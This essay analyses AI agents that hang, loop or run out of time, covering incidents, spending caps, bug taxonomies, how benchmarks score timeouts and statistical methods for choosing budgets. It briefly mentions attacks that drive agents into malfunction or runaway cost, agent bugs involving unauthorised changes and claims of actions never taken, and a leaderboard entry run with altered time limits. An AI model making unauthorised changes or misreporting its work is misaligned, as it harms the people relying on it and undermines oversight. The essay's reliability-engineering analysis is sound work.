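The accounting agent acted too fast for people to stop it. Other hangs last because they are slow or cheap. *failure containment*, a web page that collects such incidents, lists a helper agent in Claude Code that treated a permanent installation error as temporary. It ran the same installation more than 300 times over 4.6 hours and used 27 million tokens. The source is a single bug report, so the details are uncertain. On average, the agent made only about one attempt a minute, which would look like ordinary work to anyone who checked briefly. The nine-day conversation in *Agents of Chaos* was also easy to overlook.

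A hang is hardest to notice when it stops the agent that is supposed to report problems. Suppose a monitoring agent checks for failed backups and messages the operator only when it finds one. The agent hangs on Monday, and the backups start failing on Wednesday. The operator gets no message all week, just as when every backup works, and concludes that the backups are fine.

If such an agent works for 30 days on average before it hangs, and people take three days to notice, it monitors nothing for 3 of every 33 days, or 9% of the time. If failures occur independently of the hangs, it misses about 9% of them. It misses more if the failures themselves make it hang, for instance when an outage floods it with alerts.

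The remedy is a heartbeat that includes the monitor's progress, sent even when it finds nothing:

```
10:00  checked 412 events up to 09:59, none suspicious
10:05  checked 388 events up to 10:04, none suspicious
10:10  no report  → alarm
```

Operators can also plant a harmless test event from time to time and see whether the monitor reports it.

A hang in a monitoring agent also affects the systems it monitors, so operators have to decide what those systems should do while the monitor isn't responding. The systems can keep running unmonitored, or they can stop, in which case one hung monitor stalls all of them. Stopping is reasonable for payments that can wait ten minutes, but probably not for a hospital's alarm system.

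### How much hard caps solve

The best reply to these cases is that a hard cap on spending would have made most of them cheap. Suppose a company starts 1,000 runs a day, a normal run costs $0.50, 1% of runs hang, and a cap stops each run at $5. The ten hung runs cost $50 a day and the other 990 cost $495. The company can tolerate losing $50 a day without understanding why the runs hang.

The reply also applies to the accounting agent's bill. Churchill imagines a limit, checked before each paid call, that stops the agent at call 200. The agent would have stopped in under a minute, after spending about $670 at the average price of the real calls. Churchill contrasts this with a dashboard or a billing alert, which reports money already spent.

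Caps help less when actions have lasting effects. An agent allowed to change billing records can do serious damage in 200 calls, or even in one. Churchill therefore also recommends that the agent only propose corrections, which a person or a second check then applies. This would have protected the records whatever the size of the cap.

Capping each run is also enough only if runs hang independently. If all 1,000 agents read the same corrupted record or depend on the same failed service, they can all reach their caps on the same day and spend $5,000, so the company needs a second limit across all its agents. A spending cap won't free a lock held by a silent agent, so the company also needs a time limit. Stopping a hung monitoring agent at its cap also stops the monitoring.

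I think the argument that hangs are harmless holds only for a limited class of runs. A hang does little harm if the agent has limits on both time and money, can't change or block anything that others use, and has someone waiting for its answer. A test run in an isolated copy of a software project usually meets these conditions. An unattended agent with access to a company's accounts meets few of them, so the harmlessness of hangs in test runs is weak evidence that they are harmless there.

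### Hangs that outsiders cause

The calculation above also assumes that hangs are accidents. *Breaking Agents* (2025) reports that deliberate interference made agents malfunction, with failure rates above 80% in several scenarios. *Beyond Max Tokens* (2026) reports attacks that multiplied the cost of a task by up to 658, although the agents still produced correct results. Those runs finished, so they weren't hangs, but a test that checks only the final answer would not detect the attack.

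The rate of accidental hangs is no longer a useful guide if an outsider can influence an agent's input. In the 1,000-run example, an attacker who pushed every run to its $5 cap would raise the daily cost from $545 to $5,000. A tighter company-wide cap would limit the bill, but the attacker could then use up the shared allowance and stop everyone's agents. This is usually a good trade, though the interruption would still harm a company that depends on those agents.

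### Are hangs neglected?

There is a good deal of evidence against the separate claim that hangs receive too little attention for the damage they can do. Most agent frameworks have a default cap, and the MAST taxonomy lists repeated steps as a kind of failure. Galileo Research's (2026) summary of *Agents of Chaos* lists "Infinite Loop" as one of ten classes of vulnerability that the experiments revealed.

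Security specialists also have a name for part of the problem, "unbounded consumption". OWASP, a non-profit that ranks common software weaknesses, puts it sixth in its 2026 list for language models, according to Capstone Technologies Group's *AI Agents Trigger Runaway Costs for Enterprises Running Automated Workflows*. Capstone also cites Jyotika Singh of the security company Forcepoint, who distinguishes five patterns of excessive cost, ranging from "denial of wallet", in which an attacker runs up someone's bill, to runaway loops.

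That name fits a runaway retry much better than a deadlock or a stall, both of which consume almost no resources. Developers who use only the heading as a checklist could limit all resource use and still have no way to detect an agent that has gone silent.

Hangs are hard to count in collections of incidents for a similar reason. *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, a study by the security vendor Cyera, examined more than 7,200 public reports from September 2023 to May 2026. It identified 344 verified cases of damage by agents in companies, 188 of them without an outside attacker. Cyera groups runaway bills and infinite-loop charges under "financial harm", together with trading agents that lost their owners' capital. The text gives 19 such incidents, but the chart beside it gives 10. The chart also lists 30 incidents of service disruption, some of which may have begun with a hang. The study confirms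 that hangs cause losses, but its categories don't show how many incidents were hangs.

### How a study of 3,864 bugs files them

The largest relevant bug study has the same difficulty. In *Engineering Pitfalls in AI Coding Tools*, Zhang, Uddin and colleagues (2026) examined public bug reports for the coding agents Claude Code (2,343 bugs), OpenAI's Codex (1,192) and Google's Gemini CLI (329). They started with 6,051 reports that the projects had labelled as bugs and closed by 12 December 2025, then removed duplicates, obsolete reports and reports that didn't describe a real defect. They assigned each remaining bug one type, one root cause, one symptom and one location in the software.

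None of the 16 main categories of symptom is for hangs. Bugs that may be hangs appear in at least three of them, and two further labels describe causes:

| Label | Main category | Bugs |
|---|---|---|
| Symptom: timeouts and hanging | Command execution | 216 |
| Symptom: connection or timeout issues | API and server communication | 124 |
| Symptom: update or restart loops | Configuration and state | 28 |
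| Root cause: timeouts | Performance and resource limits | 121 |
| Root cause: infinite loops or recursion | Performance and resource limits | 29 |

The three symptoms add up to 368 bugs, or 9.5% of the total, and the two causes to 150, or 3.9%. The two sums can't be added together, because every bug has both a symptom and a cause, so the same bug may be counted in both.

How important hangs look depends on how one groups them. If the 368 bugs were moved out of the existing categories into their own, hangs would be the third most common symptom, behind the remaining API and server problems (584) and terminal problems (542). If only the 216 cases of "timeouts and hanging" were moved, the new category would rank ninth out of 17. The published ranking shows neither position, because command execution, in third place, combines hangs with unsupported commands and shell errors.

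The difference between the two sums shows that at least 218 of the 368 bugs with one of these symptoms have a cause other than a timeout or an infinite loop, such as a wrong setting or a network fault. A hang is therefore often the visible effect of another defect. Sorting bugs by cause makes sense for developers who want to fix them, but it makes hangs look rarer than they are for users.

The true number of hangs could be higher or lower than 368. The count includes commands that took too long and then ended with a clear error, which are failures but not hangs. It also includes programs that kept restarting, perhaps before any agent had begun its work. It leaves out some bugs that could qualify, such as login loops, which count as authentication errors, and stalled image uploads, which count as media problems.

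Agents that repeat themselves are especially hard to classify. Zhang and colleagues have a category for the model's own behaviour, with 271 bugs, but none of its five subcategories is for repetition. They cover harmful content, unsuitable agreement, unauthorised changes, misleading output and actions that the model only claimed to have taken. An agent that reads the same file 50 times could appear under "infinite loops or recursion" as a cause, but its symptom would have to go under another heading.

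*Understanding Agent-Reactive Bugs at the Model-Harness Boundary*, by contrast, lists retry loops and hangs as separate symptoms, which together account for 16% of its reports. The true share in the larger study may be lower, since the smaller one covers only bugs that arise between the model and the harness, where one would expect more loops. Still, the 16% figure shows that researchers can count these failures when their classification scheme includes them.

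This supports the claim that hangs are often undercounted, rather than neglected in general. Developers, researchers and security specialists all know about hangs, and there is a name for the expensive ones. But records often split hangs among other categories of failure, and benchmarks that count a timeout as a wrong answer also mix them with other failures. Anyone deciding how many resources to devote to the problem will therefore find a count of hangs that is too low, or no count at all.

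### What reports can't show about frequency

Even with better categories, bug reports would not show how often agents hang. Suppose a tracker contains 20 different bugs that make an agent hang, and users have started a million runs. If each bug affected 5 runs, 1 run in 10,000 hung, but if each affected 5,000, 1 in 10 did. With duplicates removed, the tracker would list the same 20 bugs in both cases.

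The selection of reports can also distort the count in either direction. Zhang and colleagues suggest that developers mostly report problems that block their work and tolerate or correct poor model output. That would overrepresent hangs that stop a person at the keyboard. Other hangs may go unreported, because a user who presses Stop and succeeds on the second attempt has little reason to write a report, and nobody may be present when an unattended agent hangs. The study also includes only closed reports. A report of a weekly hang that no one can reproduce may stay open for a long time, so some of the most troublesome cases could be missing.

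The researchers didn't reproduce the bugs, and inferred each one's location from its description and the discussion below it. This is a real weakness for hangs, because a user who sees a frozen screen often can't tell whether the model, the network or a command caused it. The reports are also about a year old, and developers have changed all three tools since.

Incident reports select even more strongly, since an incident has to be costly or strange enough for someone to publish it. Ten thousand hung runs at $5 each cost as much as a single $50,000 bill that makes the news, but they probably appear only in the companies' own accounts. The accounting agent's case shows that a hang can be expensive, but it doesn't show how often hangs occur or what a typical one costs. Estimating those requires a record of all runs, including those that finished normally and those that no one complained about.

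## How benchmarks score a run that runs out of time

Benchmarks come closer to such a record, because testers log every run whether or not anyone complains. But they usually publish only a single pass rate, which doesn't show what each agent was doing when its time ran out.

### What a timeout can mean

Here are four agents at the end of a 30-minute limit:

```
agent  at minute 30                                    cause
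A      reads the same two files for the 90th time      hang
B      repairs the last of 12 failing tests            slow but sound work
C      waits for a package server that has shut down   broken test environment
D      trains a model that needs 50 minutes            limit too low
```

All four runs count as failures in the pass rate, although agent A needs a repair, agent B needs more time or a faster model, and agents C and D may have done nothing wrong.

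Two checks help to separate these causes. The tester can run a solution known to be correct in the same environment, and can run the agent again with much more time:

| Cause | Known solution finishes within the limit | Agent finishes with much more time |
|---|---|---|
| Hang | Yes | No |
| Slow but sound work | Yes | Yes |
| Broken test environment | No | No |
| Limit too low | No | Yes |

Neither check is conclusive. An agent that looped once may not loop in a new run, and a server that was down may be back up. The known solution may also be unusually fast and finish within a limit that other sound approaches would exceed.

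Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a widely used benchmark of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, have had limits that were too low. According to the release note for version 2.1 (Terminal-Bench, 2026), eight of the 89 tasks in version 2.0 had too few resources for at least one valid approach to finish consistently. *Benchmarks as Software* (Buchanan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes the repairs, including one to a task about cracking an archive's password. The maintainers changed only that task's time and memory limits, and its average pass rate rose from 75.0% to 86.7%.

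### One run under four rules

Benchmarks also differ in how they treat runs that time out. Terminal-Bench runs its tests on whatever state the agent left, so a run that timed out can still pass.

*TML-bench* (Pinchuk, 2026) is stricter. Agents have 240, 600 or 1,200 seconds to train models on tables of data and save their predictions in a submission file. A run that exceeds its limit by more than a small grace period counts as a timeout, even if the file exists.

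*PAST-Bench* (Xue, Ding and colleagues, 2026) tests whether personal assistants improve by remembering earlier sessions. It gives zero to any session that times out or crashes and does not rerun it.

*SpecPath* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests whether coding agents write equally correct programs when they receive the same requirements in different ways. It counts a timeout as the agent's failure but excludes runs spoiled by the model provider or the test machinery. If the provider's usage limits interrupt a run, it allows up to three tries with the same time limit.

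Suppose an agent has 1,200 seconds to predict which customers will leave a bank:

```
0 s      run starts
700 s    agent saves good predictions
710 s    agent starts training a second model to improve on them
1,200 s  time runs out, with the first file still in place
```

The four rules treat this run as follows:

| Rule | Result | Effect on the published figures |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal-Bench | Pass | Raises the pass rate |
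| TML-bench | Timeout | Lowers the success rate but not the main score |
| PAST-Bench | Zero | Lowers the average score |
| SpecPath | Agent failure | Lowers the success rate |

Pinchuk calculates TML-bench's main score from the first five successful runs, so a run that fails because it runs out of time doesn't change the score. An agent that needs ten attempts to produce five valid files can get the same score as one that needs only five. The difference appears only in the success rate, which Pinchuk reports separately.

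The best rule depends on how people would use the agent. Someone who collects the file at the deadline would be happy with this run, while a program that waits for the agent to finish would get nothing. The stricter rules also test whether an agent can manage its time, which is fair only if the agent knows the deadline. Terminal-Bench has told agents their time limit since version 3.0.

Now suppose the model provider's service fails at 705 seconds and returns an error. Wu and colleagues would exclude the run if no retry succeeded. Under the PAST-Bench rule, the run would score zero if the error crashed the agent. But testers can exclude only faults that appear in the log. If the provider merely slowed down, the log would show an ordinary timeout, and all four rules would treat the run as one.

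Excluding runs can change a result considerably. Wu and colleagues excluded 276 of the 1,470 runs in SpecPath: 93 because of provider failures, 170 because of faulty records and 13 because of the grading system. The success rate was 77.7% (928 of the remaining 1,194 runs), but would have been 63.1% if the excluded runs had counted as failures. Excluding them is reasonable if faults occur at random, but the provider failures were concentrated in two model families. Long runs also have more time to encounter a fault, so exclusion may remove difficult tasks more often than easy ones.

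The choice of time limit matters more when a timeout scores zero. Xue and colleagues normally allow 300 seconds, but they gave one agent, Agent-Zero, 1,200 seconds because it divides its work among subagents and often ran out of time before completing a single task. The longer limit avoided many zeros that would have reflected only its speed, but it also meant that the agents didn't compete under equal limits. Another agent, running Kimi K2.6, averaged 257.9 seconds per session, which Xue and colleagues attribute to a slow connection to the model. Most of its sessions must have finished, since it scored an average of 0.73 out of 1 with memory switched on. But its average time was close enough to the limit that a slowdown at the provider could have turned successes into zeros.

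### Timeouts in Terminal-Bench 2.1

Buchanan and colleagues' study of Terminal-Bench has the most detailed figures on timeouts. It began as a search for defective tasks. Software agents collected bug reports and logs, labelled possible defects and proposed repairs, which the benchmark's maintainers reviewed. They repaired 28 of the 89 tasks. The instructions and tests disagreed in 16 of these, an external dependency, such as a software package, had changed in 12, and the environment or its resources were inadequate in 8. Some tasks had more than one defect.

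Where a time limit was too tight, the maintainers raised it to give the known solution and the tests at least 1.5 times as long as they needed. This guarantees that the task can be done within the limit, without tuning the limit to particular agents.

The researchers then ran 19 agents, each a model paired with a harness, on both versions. The repairs changed individual scores by up to 12 percentage points, but the ranking stayed much the same. Most of the change came from fixing tests that had rejected valid solutions, so tight limits were not the tasks' main defect.

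Even after the repairs, more than half of the failed runs on version 2.1 ended in a timeout. The share ranged from 18% with Google's Gemini CLI to 68% with Anthropic's Claude Code. This share depends on how many runs failed as well as how many timed out, so Claude Code didn't necessarily time out more often. The harnesses also ran different models, so the range can't be attributed to the harnesses alone.

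Of the timed-out runs that the researchers graded, 11.8% passed. Some of these agents may have been checking finished work, and others may have reached the goal without recognising it, like the household agents described earlier. Suppose an agent passes 60% of its runs and half of its failed runs timed out. If 11.8% of all its timed-out runs pass, those passes account for about 2.7 points of its pass rate. Under TML-bench's rule, its score would drop to 57.3%, enough to change its place on a close leaderboard.

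These figures exclude about 27% of the original runs, which ended in infrastructure failures such as crashed test environments or interrupted connections to a provider. Buchanan and colleagues removed these runs to avoid blaming the agents for those failures. They kept only passes, wrong answers and agent timeouts, so a run that timed out because the provider was slow would still be in the data.

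### Up to 32 times the time limit

Buchanan and colleagues raised the time limits to up to 32 times their original length to find out what more time would change. A task with a 15-minute limit could then run for up to eight hours. This was expensive, so they tested only some of the agents.

If an agent regularly got permanently stuck on these tasks, some of its runs should have timed out even at the largest limit. But most of the agents tested had few timeouts at that limit, so many of the runs that timed out under the normal limit were probably slow rather than stuck. The longer runs were separate attempts, so they can't show what happened in any particular earlier run.

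The result doesn't rule out every hang. An agent that loops for an hour and then recovers just looks slow in this experiment. One that loops until it gives up or reaches some other limit would not count as a timeout either.

Small models in the Qwen 3.5 family still timed out at the largest limit. The timeout counts alone don't show whether these models were looping, as small models often do in other studies, or were very slow.

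The researchers also measured coverage, the estimated chance that at least one of several attempts solves a task. For Qwen 3.5 9B, Qwen 3.5 27B and Gemma 4 31B, coverage rose with more time but levelled off well below that of the stronger models. For most agents, the tasks still unsolved at the end were too difficult.

The extra time also changed a comparison between harnesses. Under the normal limit, GPT-5.4 scored about 20 points higher in OpenAI's Codex than in Terminus-2, the benchmark's own basic harness. With the longest limit, most of this gap disappeared. For GPT-5.4 mini, the gap shrank from 30 points to 5. Codex's advantage was therefore mostly speed, which matters to a user who is waiting for an answer. But the original 20-point gap could easily mislead someone who wants to know which problems the model can solve.

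SpecPath contains a smaller test of the same kind. Wu and colleagues repeated 41 runs that had timed out after 1,200 seconds, this time with a limit of 2,400 seconds. All 41 finished. Of the 32 with valid records, 26 were correct. Because they repeated only runs that had timed out, some of the repeats might have finished within the old limit by chance. The result still suggests that very few of these runs were on tasks where the agent always gets stuck.

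Extra time can raise a score, so a leaderboard has to enforce its time limits. Terminal-Bench's *Leaderboard Integrity and Timeouts* (2025) describes an agent, OB-1, whose developers had to resubmit their results with the correct time limits. OB-1 then returned to first place. Terminal-Bench now lists changing the time limits as a form of cheating, although OB-1's developers said they hadn't known this.

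### Limits on steps and tokens

A limit on steps doesn't penalise an agent for a slow provider. *EpiBench* (Dong, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) sets one for agents that search scientific papers and combine evidence from figures and tables. Each task is a series of questions, with a default limit of ten steps per question. An agent that runs out of steps gets one more chance to summarise its findings and answer. This is a fifth way to treat an exhausted budget, and it means an agent that has enough evidence but keeps searching can still answer.

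The researchers compared limits of 5, 10 and 15 steps. With 10 steps instead of 5, agents succeeded more often and far fewer runs failed because of the limit. Raising the limit to 15 changed neither rate much. By then, agents were evidently failing mainly for other reasons, such as misreading a figure.

The design of the tasks may partly explain why the gains flattened. An agent succeeds only if it answers every question correctly. On tasks that require it to reuse earlier evidence, it has no tools for the last question, so more steps help little there. When Dong and colleagues allowed tools for that question, success rose substantially. Ten steps is therefore a sensible limit for this benchmark and these models, but not a general estimate of how many steps research takes.

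METR, an organisation that tests AI agents, tries to keep the limit from deciding the result. It measures an agent's *time horizon*, the length of task at which the agent is expected to succeed half the time. Task length is the time a human expert needs, so an agent with a two-hour horizon might finish a two-hour task in 20 minutes.

As METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains, the organisation runs each task six times with limits on tokens and time. It restarts runs when the infrastructure breaks, and afterwards it checks whether the model had enough tokens. A generous limit is important here because a tight one mainly cuts off long tasks, and the time horizon depends on how success falls as tasks get longer. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, fit this curve:

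probability of success = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the human time for the task, h is the agent's horizon, β sets how steeply success falls, and σ turns the result into a probability. At t = h the probability is 50%. With natural logarithms and β = 1, the formula simplifies to h/(h + t), so an agent with a four-hour horizon solves a third of eight-hour tasks. If a token limit cuts off half of those successes, the agent solves only a sixth, and its horizon judged from these tasks alone would appear to be 1.6 hours instead of four.

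The effect can be even larger in real tests. *More compute, more capability*, a report by the UK AI Security Institute, estimates time horizons for cybersecurity tasks at 80% reliability. For the strongest models, raising the limit from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens per task increased the estimate from roughly 2 hours to 14. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026) tested up to 12 models on seven benchmarks and found that fixed limits increasingly understate what newer models can do, so a model that seems to have stopped improving may only have reached the limit.

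Kwa and colleagues also read a sample of failed runs, which let them identify causes that can't be inferred from a score. Of 31 failures by a GPT-4 model from 2023, 12 consisted of repeating failed actions. Of 32 failures by o1, a reasoning model from 2024, 2 were of this kind and 16 were cases of giving up too early. The samples are small and the models are old, but the counts suggest that the newer model got stuck less often.

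### Noise from the test machines

Two testers can set the same time limit but give their agents different computing resources. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) reports an experiment that ran the same model and harness on the same Terminal-Bench 2.0 tasks under six resource settings. The strictest setting ended a run as soon as it exceeded the recommended amount, while the most generous had no cap.

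| Resources | Runs with infrastructure errors | Success compared with the strictest setting |
|---|---|---|
| Recommended amount, strictly enforced | 5.8% | – |
| Up to 3 times that amount | 2.1% | No clear difference |
| No cap | 0.5% | 6 percentage points higher |

Extra resources, up to three times the recommended amount, mainly served to prevent crashes. The success rate hardly changed, because most of the agents that had crashed were not on their way to a correct solution. Beyond that point, the success rate rose faster than the error rate fell, because the agents could now use methods that had required too many resources before.

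One task requires the agent to fit a statistical model. Some agents begin by installing a large collection of data-science software, and under a strict memory limit they run out of memory before they have written any code. Others write the mathematics themselves and need much less memory. A strict memory limit favours the second approach, much as a short time limit favours a fast harness.

Time limits add another source of noise. Anthropic noticed that pass rates varied with the time of day but did not measure the effect. The probable cause was slower model responses when traffic was heavy. Such delays could easily matter in a long run, since an agent that makes 100 model calls loses five minutes if each call takes six seconds instead of three.

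The size of the effect depends on the benchmark. On SWE-bench, whose tasks need less memory, five times as much memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic recommends being sceptical of any lead under 3 points unless both agents ran under the same documented conditions.

The Terminal-Bench team used Anthropic's method to set the limits for version 4.0, released in 2026. They ran the tasks with far more resources than the tasks should need, then looked for a setting that didn't affect the scores. Every task now has a limit of eight hours. The strongest models rarely or never reach it, but Claude Sonnet 5 sometimes does. It used 21.6 billion tokens on the benchmark, compared with 6.5 billion for Claude Opus 5, and its running times varied widely. A timeout is now much less likely to cut off a run that was going well and needed only a few more minutes. But an agent that hangs in its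 first minute can occupy a machine for almost eight hours.

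## Measuring non-termination and choosing a budget

A generous limit lets slow runs finish but wastes money on hung ones, so choosing one requires estimating how many more runs would finish with more time. The average run time doesn't help, because a single endless run makes it infinite. *Formalizing Preferences Over Runtime Distributions* (Graham, Leyton-Brown and Roughgarden, 2022) compares two programs that each get 100 problems. Program A solves 99 of them in a second each but hasn't finished the last after ten days. Program B spends ten days on every problem and solves none. Almost anyone would choose A, even though its average could turn out to be much longer. If A needed a century for its last problem and B would have solved each of its problems on the eleventh day, A's average would be a year and B's eleven days.

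Averaging only the finished runs is no better, because it ignores the hangs. An agent that finishes one of ten runs in five minutes and hangs in the other nine would have an average run time of five minutes.

### Estimating completion from censored runs

Runs that reach their time limit are censored, like patients in a medical study who move away or are still alive when it ends. The usual way to handle censoring is the *Kaplan–Meier estimator*, which uses each run for as long as it was observed.

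Suppose a tester starts ten runs with a 30-minute limit. Five finish after 5, 8, 12, 20 and 25 minutes, a server fault ends one at 15 minutes, and four reach the limit. At each finish, the estimator multiplies the share of unfinished runs by (1 − 1/n), where n is the number of runs still going just before:

| Minute | Event | Runs still going | Estimated share unfinished |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | Finish | 10 | 90% |
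| 8 | Finish | 9 | 80% |
| 12 | Finish | 8 | 70% |
| 15 | Server fault | 7 | 70% |
| 20 | Finish | 6 | 58.3% |
| 25 | Finish | 5 | 46.7% |
| 30 | Limit | 4 | 46.7% |

The estimated chance of finishing within 30 minutes is therefore 53%. It would be 50% if the lost run counted as a failure (5 of 10) and 56% if the tester dropped it (5 of 9). The estimator assumes the lost run had the same chance of finishing as the six other runs still going at 15 minutes. Two of those six finished, so the lost run counts as a third of a finish. The estimate would have been 56% if the fault had occurred in the first minute and 50% if it had occurred at minute 29.

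With only ten runs, the 95% confidence interval is about 21% to 86%, so the choice between the three methods hardly matters. It matters more when a large benchmark loses many runs. Buchanan and colleagues excluded 27% of their runs. If 60% of the rest had passed, the pass rate for all runs could have been anywhere from 44% to 71%, depending on how the excluded runs would have ended.

The estimator assumes that the fault had nothing to do with the run's progress. A power cut meets this condition, but a crash caused by an agent running out of memory does not, because that agent may have been less likely to succeed than the others. *A Competing-Hazards Systematization of Loss of Control in Autonomous Agents* (Bouke, 2026) requires the limit to be part of the study's design and independent of what happens in the run. A run stopped by a loop detector therefore can't count as censored, since the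 detector picks out runs that are going badly.

The table also gives a median of 25 minutes, the point by which more than half of the runs have finished. The area under the curve up to 30 minutes is the *restricted mean*, the average time a run uses before it finishes or reaches the limit. Here it is 21.8 minutes. Unlike the ordinary average, it is always finite. The data do not show what would have happened after 30 minutes.

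### Wrong answers as a competing ending

So far, a finish has meant any ending the agent chose. Now suppose that the runs that finished at 8 and 12 minutes gave wrong answers. Treating them as censored would be a mistake, because a censored run might still succeed later, and these runs ended when they submitted their answers.

Statisticians call such endings *competing risks*. In the correct calculation, each right answer adds the share of runs that had not yet ended in any way, divided by the number still going. This gives 10% at 5 minutes, 70%/6 = 11.7% at 20 minutes and 58.3%/5 = 11.7% at 25 minutes, for a total of 33%.

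| Treatment of wrong answers | Right | Wrong | Still running at 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Censored | 40% | – | 60% |
| Competing ending | 33% | 20% | 47% |

The 40% estimates how many runs would succeed if wrong answers were impossible, which is of little use to someone who will receive wrong answers. *Competing Risks* (2025) shows that this error grows with the probability of the competing event, here a wrong answer, so it most overstates the success rate of the agents that answer wrongly most often. Honest reports of failure and stops by a loop detector are also competing events.

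### Counting a timeout as ten times the limit

Organisers of competitions between problem-solving programs need a single score that covers both speed and timeouts. A common choice is PAR10, the *penalised average runtime* with a factor of ten. *Towards Meta-Algorithm Selection* (2020) defines it for a program that takes time t under a limit C:

score = t if t ≤ C, otherwise 10 × C

The score is then averaged over all problems, and lower is better. The penalty discourages programs that are usually fast but often fail to finish. When *ParamILS* (2014), a tool that tunes programs automatically, minimised the median time instead, the resulting settings timed out on many problems, though always on fewer than half.

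The obvious objection is that the factor is arbitrary. In this example, each agent has ten runs and a 30-minute limit:

| Agent | Runs finished | Time per finished run | Score with factor 2 | Score with factor 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 6 | 5 min | 27 | 123 |
| Y | 7 | 25 min | 35.5 | 107.5 |

Agent X scores better with a penalty factor of 2, and agent Y scores better with a factor of 10. They tie at about 4.8, and the data provide no basis for choosing a factor above or below that. Graham and colleagues also note that an agent's score can improve merely because the limit rises. If one of agent X's timeouts would have finished at 31 minutes, a 32-minute limit would improve its PAR10 score from 123 to about 102.

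In practice, the factor may matter less than the limit. *Practical, Utilitarian Algorithm Configuration* (Graham, Rojas Velez and Leyton-Brown, 2025) reanalysed the 2023 SAT Competition, in which programs try to determine whether a logical formula can be true. The competition used a factor of 2 and a limit of 5,000 seconds. With that limit, the same program would have won whatever the factor. With a limit below about 1,000 seconds, the fourth-placed program would have won.

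If one program's completion curve is never below another's, it wins under any limit or factor. This seldom settles the ranking, since the 2023 winner beat only two of the other programs this way. Publishing the whole curve still lets readers apply their own deadline.

PAR10 also counts every finished run as correct, which is reasonable for these programs but not for agents. An agent that immediately answers "done" would get an almost perfect score unless wrong answers also received the penalty.

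### The expected cost of a success

Cost per success is easier to interpret. Suppose a user stops each attempt at a cutoff B and starts again from scratch until one succeeds. Let T be the time an attempt would need to succeed, which is infinite if it never would. An attempt then costs min(T, B), and succeeds with probability P(T ≤ B). If it fails, the user is back at the start and faces the same expected cost C again:

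C = E[min(T, B)] + (1 − P(T ≤ B)) × C

Solving for C gives

C = E[min(T, B)] / P(T ≤ B)

The numerator is the restricted mean from above. *Cost-of-Pass* (2025) uses the same ratio in dollars, dividing a model's average cost per attempt by its success rate.

Now let 60% of attempts succeed at 10 minutes, 20% at 40 minutes and 20% never:

| Cutoff | Average time per attempt | Attempts that succeed | Expected time per success |
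|---|---|---|---|
| 9 min | 9 min | 0% | Infinite |
| 10 min | 10 min | 60% | 16.7 min |
| 20 min | 14 min | 60% | 23.3 min |
| 40 min | 22 min | 80% | 27.5 min |
| 60 min | 26 min | 80% | 32.5 min |
| None | Infinite | 80% | Infinite |

The best cutoff is 10 minutes, although a longer one would let more attempts succeed. A 9-minute cutoff makes success impossible, while a 20-minute cutoff raises the cost by only 40%, so a longer cutoff is the safer choice when the success times are uncertain.

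The formula requires a reliable way to recognise success and a real fresh start, which isn't possible for an agent that has already sent emails or paid invoices.

### Slow attempts or slow tasks?

The formula also assumes that the differences between attempts are due to chance. But perhaps 60% of the tasks always take 10 minutes, 20% always take 40, and the rest are impossible for this agent. One run per task would produce the same data in both cases, but the best use of 40 minutes would be different:

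| Use of 40 minutes | Success if times vary by chance | Success if times depend on the task |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt of 40 minutes | 80% | 80% |
| Four attempts of 10 minutes | 97% | 60% |

If how long a run takes depends on the task, restarting a 40-minute task every 10 minutes will never solve it. The user then has to decide whether to let unfinished runs continue. Suppose 40 out of 100 tasks are unfinished after 10 minutes, and running each for another 30 minutes would solve 20 of them. That takes 1,200 more minutes, or 60 minutes per additional success, so the longer limit is worthwhile only if a success is worth more than an hour of the agent's time.

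Running each task more than once shows whether the outcome depends on chance or on the task. With a 10-minute cutoff, two runs of the same task would have the same outcome 52% of the time if only chance mattered, and 100% of the time if only the task mattered.

Coding agents seem closer to the second case. *Continue or Restart?* (Srinivasan, Li and colleagues, 2026) analysed 147,002 runs from four combinations of model and harness, and measured how strongly outcomes cluster by task. A score of 0 means that runs of the same task are no more alike than runs of different tasks, and 1 means that runs of the same task always end the same way. The results ranged from 0.71 to 0.82.

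They then used the recorded runs to simulate restarts after 20,000 tokens, with total limits between 30,000 and 100,000 tokens. Continuing the original run was better on success and cost combined in 216 of 224 comparisons, and seven of the other eight were ties. With one agent and a limit of 75,000 tokens, continuing solved 28.7% of tasks, while restarting the half of the runs that looked least promising solved 20.7% and used slightly more tokens. One reason is that a restarted agent has to explore the project again with only 55,000 tokens left. Another is that the early part of a run hardly helped predict which of several runs on the same task would succeed. The study covers only open-weight models and restarts that discard all earlier work.

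Keeping some of that work can help. *Continue or Restart?*, by Srinivasan and colleagues, cites a result from *Fail-Fast, Restart-Smart* (2026) in which letting a restarted agent reuse the edits from its abandoned run raised one model's success rate from 66.6% to 71.8%, compared with 66.8% for restarts from scratch.

A cutoff that helps one model can badly hurt another. In *Monitor Accuracy Isn't the Answer*, Jain and Vedam (2026) gave two models the same seven coding tasks with a total of 30 model calls each. Restarting after 16 calls raised the estimated success rate of GPT-5.6 Luna by 2.29 percentage points and lowered that of DeepSeek V4 Flash by 42.29 points. Luna usually succeeded early, but many of DeepSeek's successes came after call 16. Luna's gain depended on a single failed run and disappeared when the researchers added 12 more tasks.

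### Restarting without knowing the success times

In 1993, Luby, Sinclair and Zuckerman found a restart schedule for randomised programs whose running times follow an unknown distribution. In units of some basic length, the attempts last

1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 1, 1, 2, 1, 1, 2, 4, 8, …

After every two attempts of a given length, the schedule adds one of twice that length. The first 15 attempts take 32 units, with 8 units each going to attempts of length 1, 2, 4 and 8. The schedule therefore does not depend on a single guess about the right length.

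With a unit of 10 minutes and the chances from the earlier example, the expected time per success is about 17.4 minutes, close to the 16.7 minutes of the best fixed cutoff. If times depend on the task, the schedule also solves the 40-minute tasks, but only after 120 minutes, because six shorter attempts come first. It runs forever on impossible tasks, so it still needs a total limit.

According to *Black-box Acceleration of Las Vegas Algorithms and Algorithmic Reverse Jensen's Inequalities* (2023), the schedule's expected time exceeds the best possible by at most a logarithmic factor, but it can be slower than never restarting, for example when a program always takes the same time.

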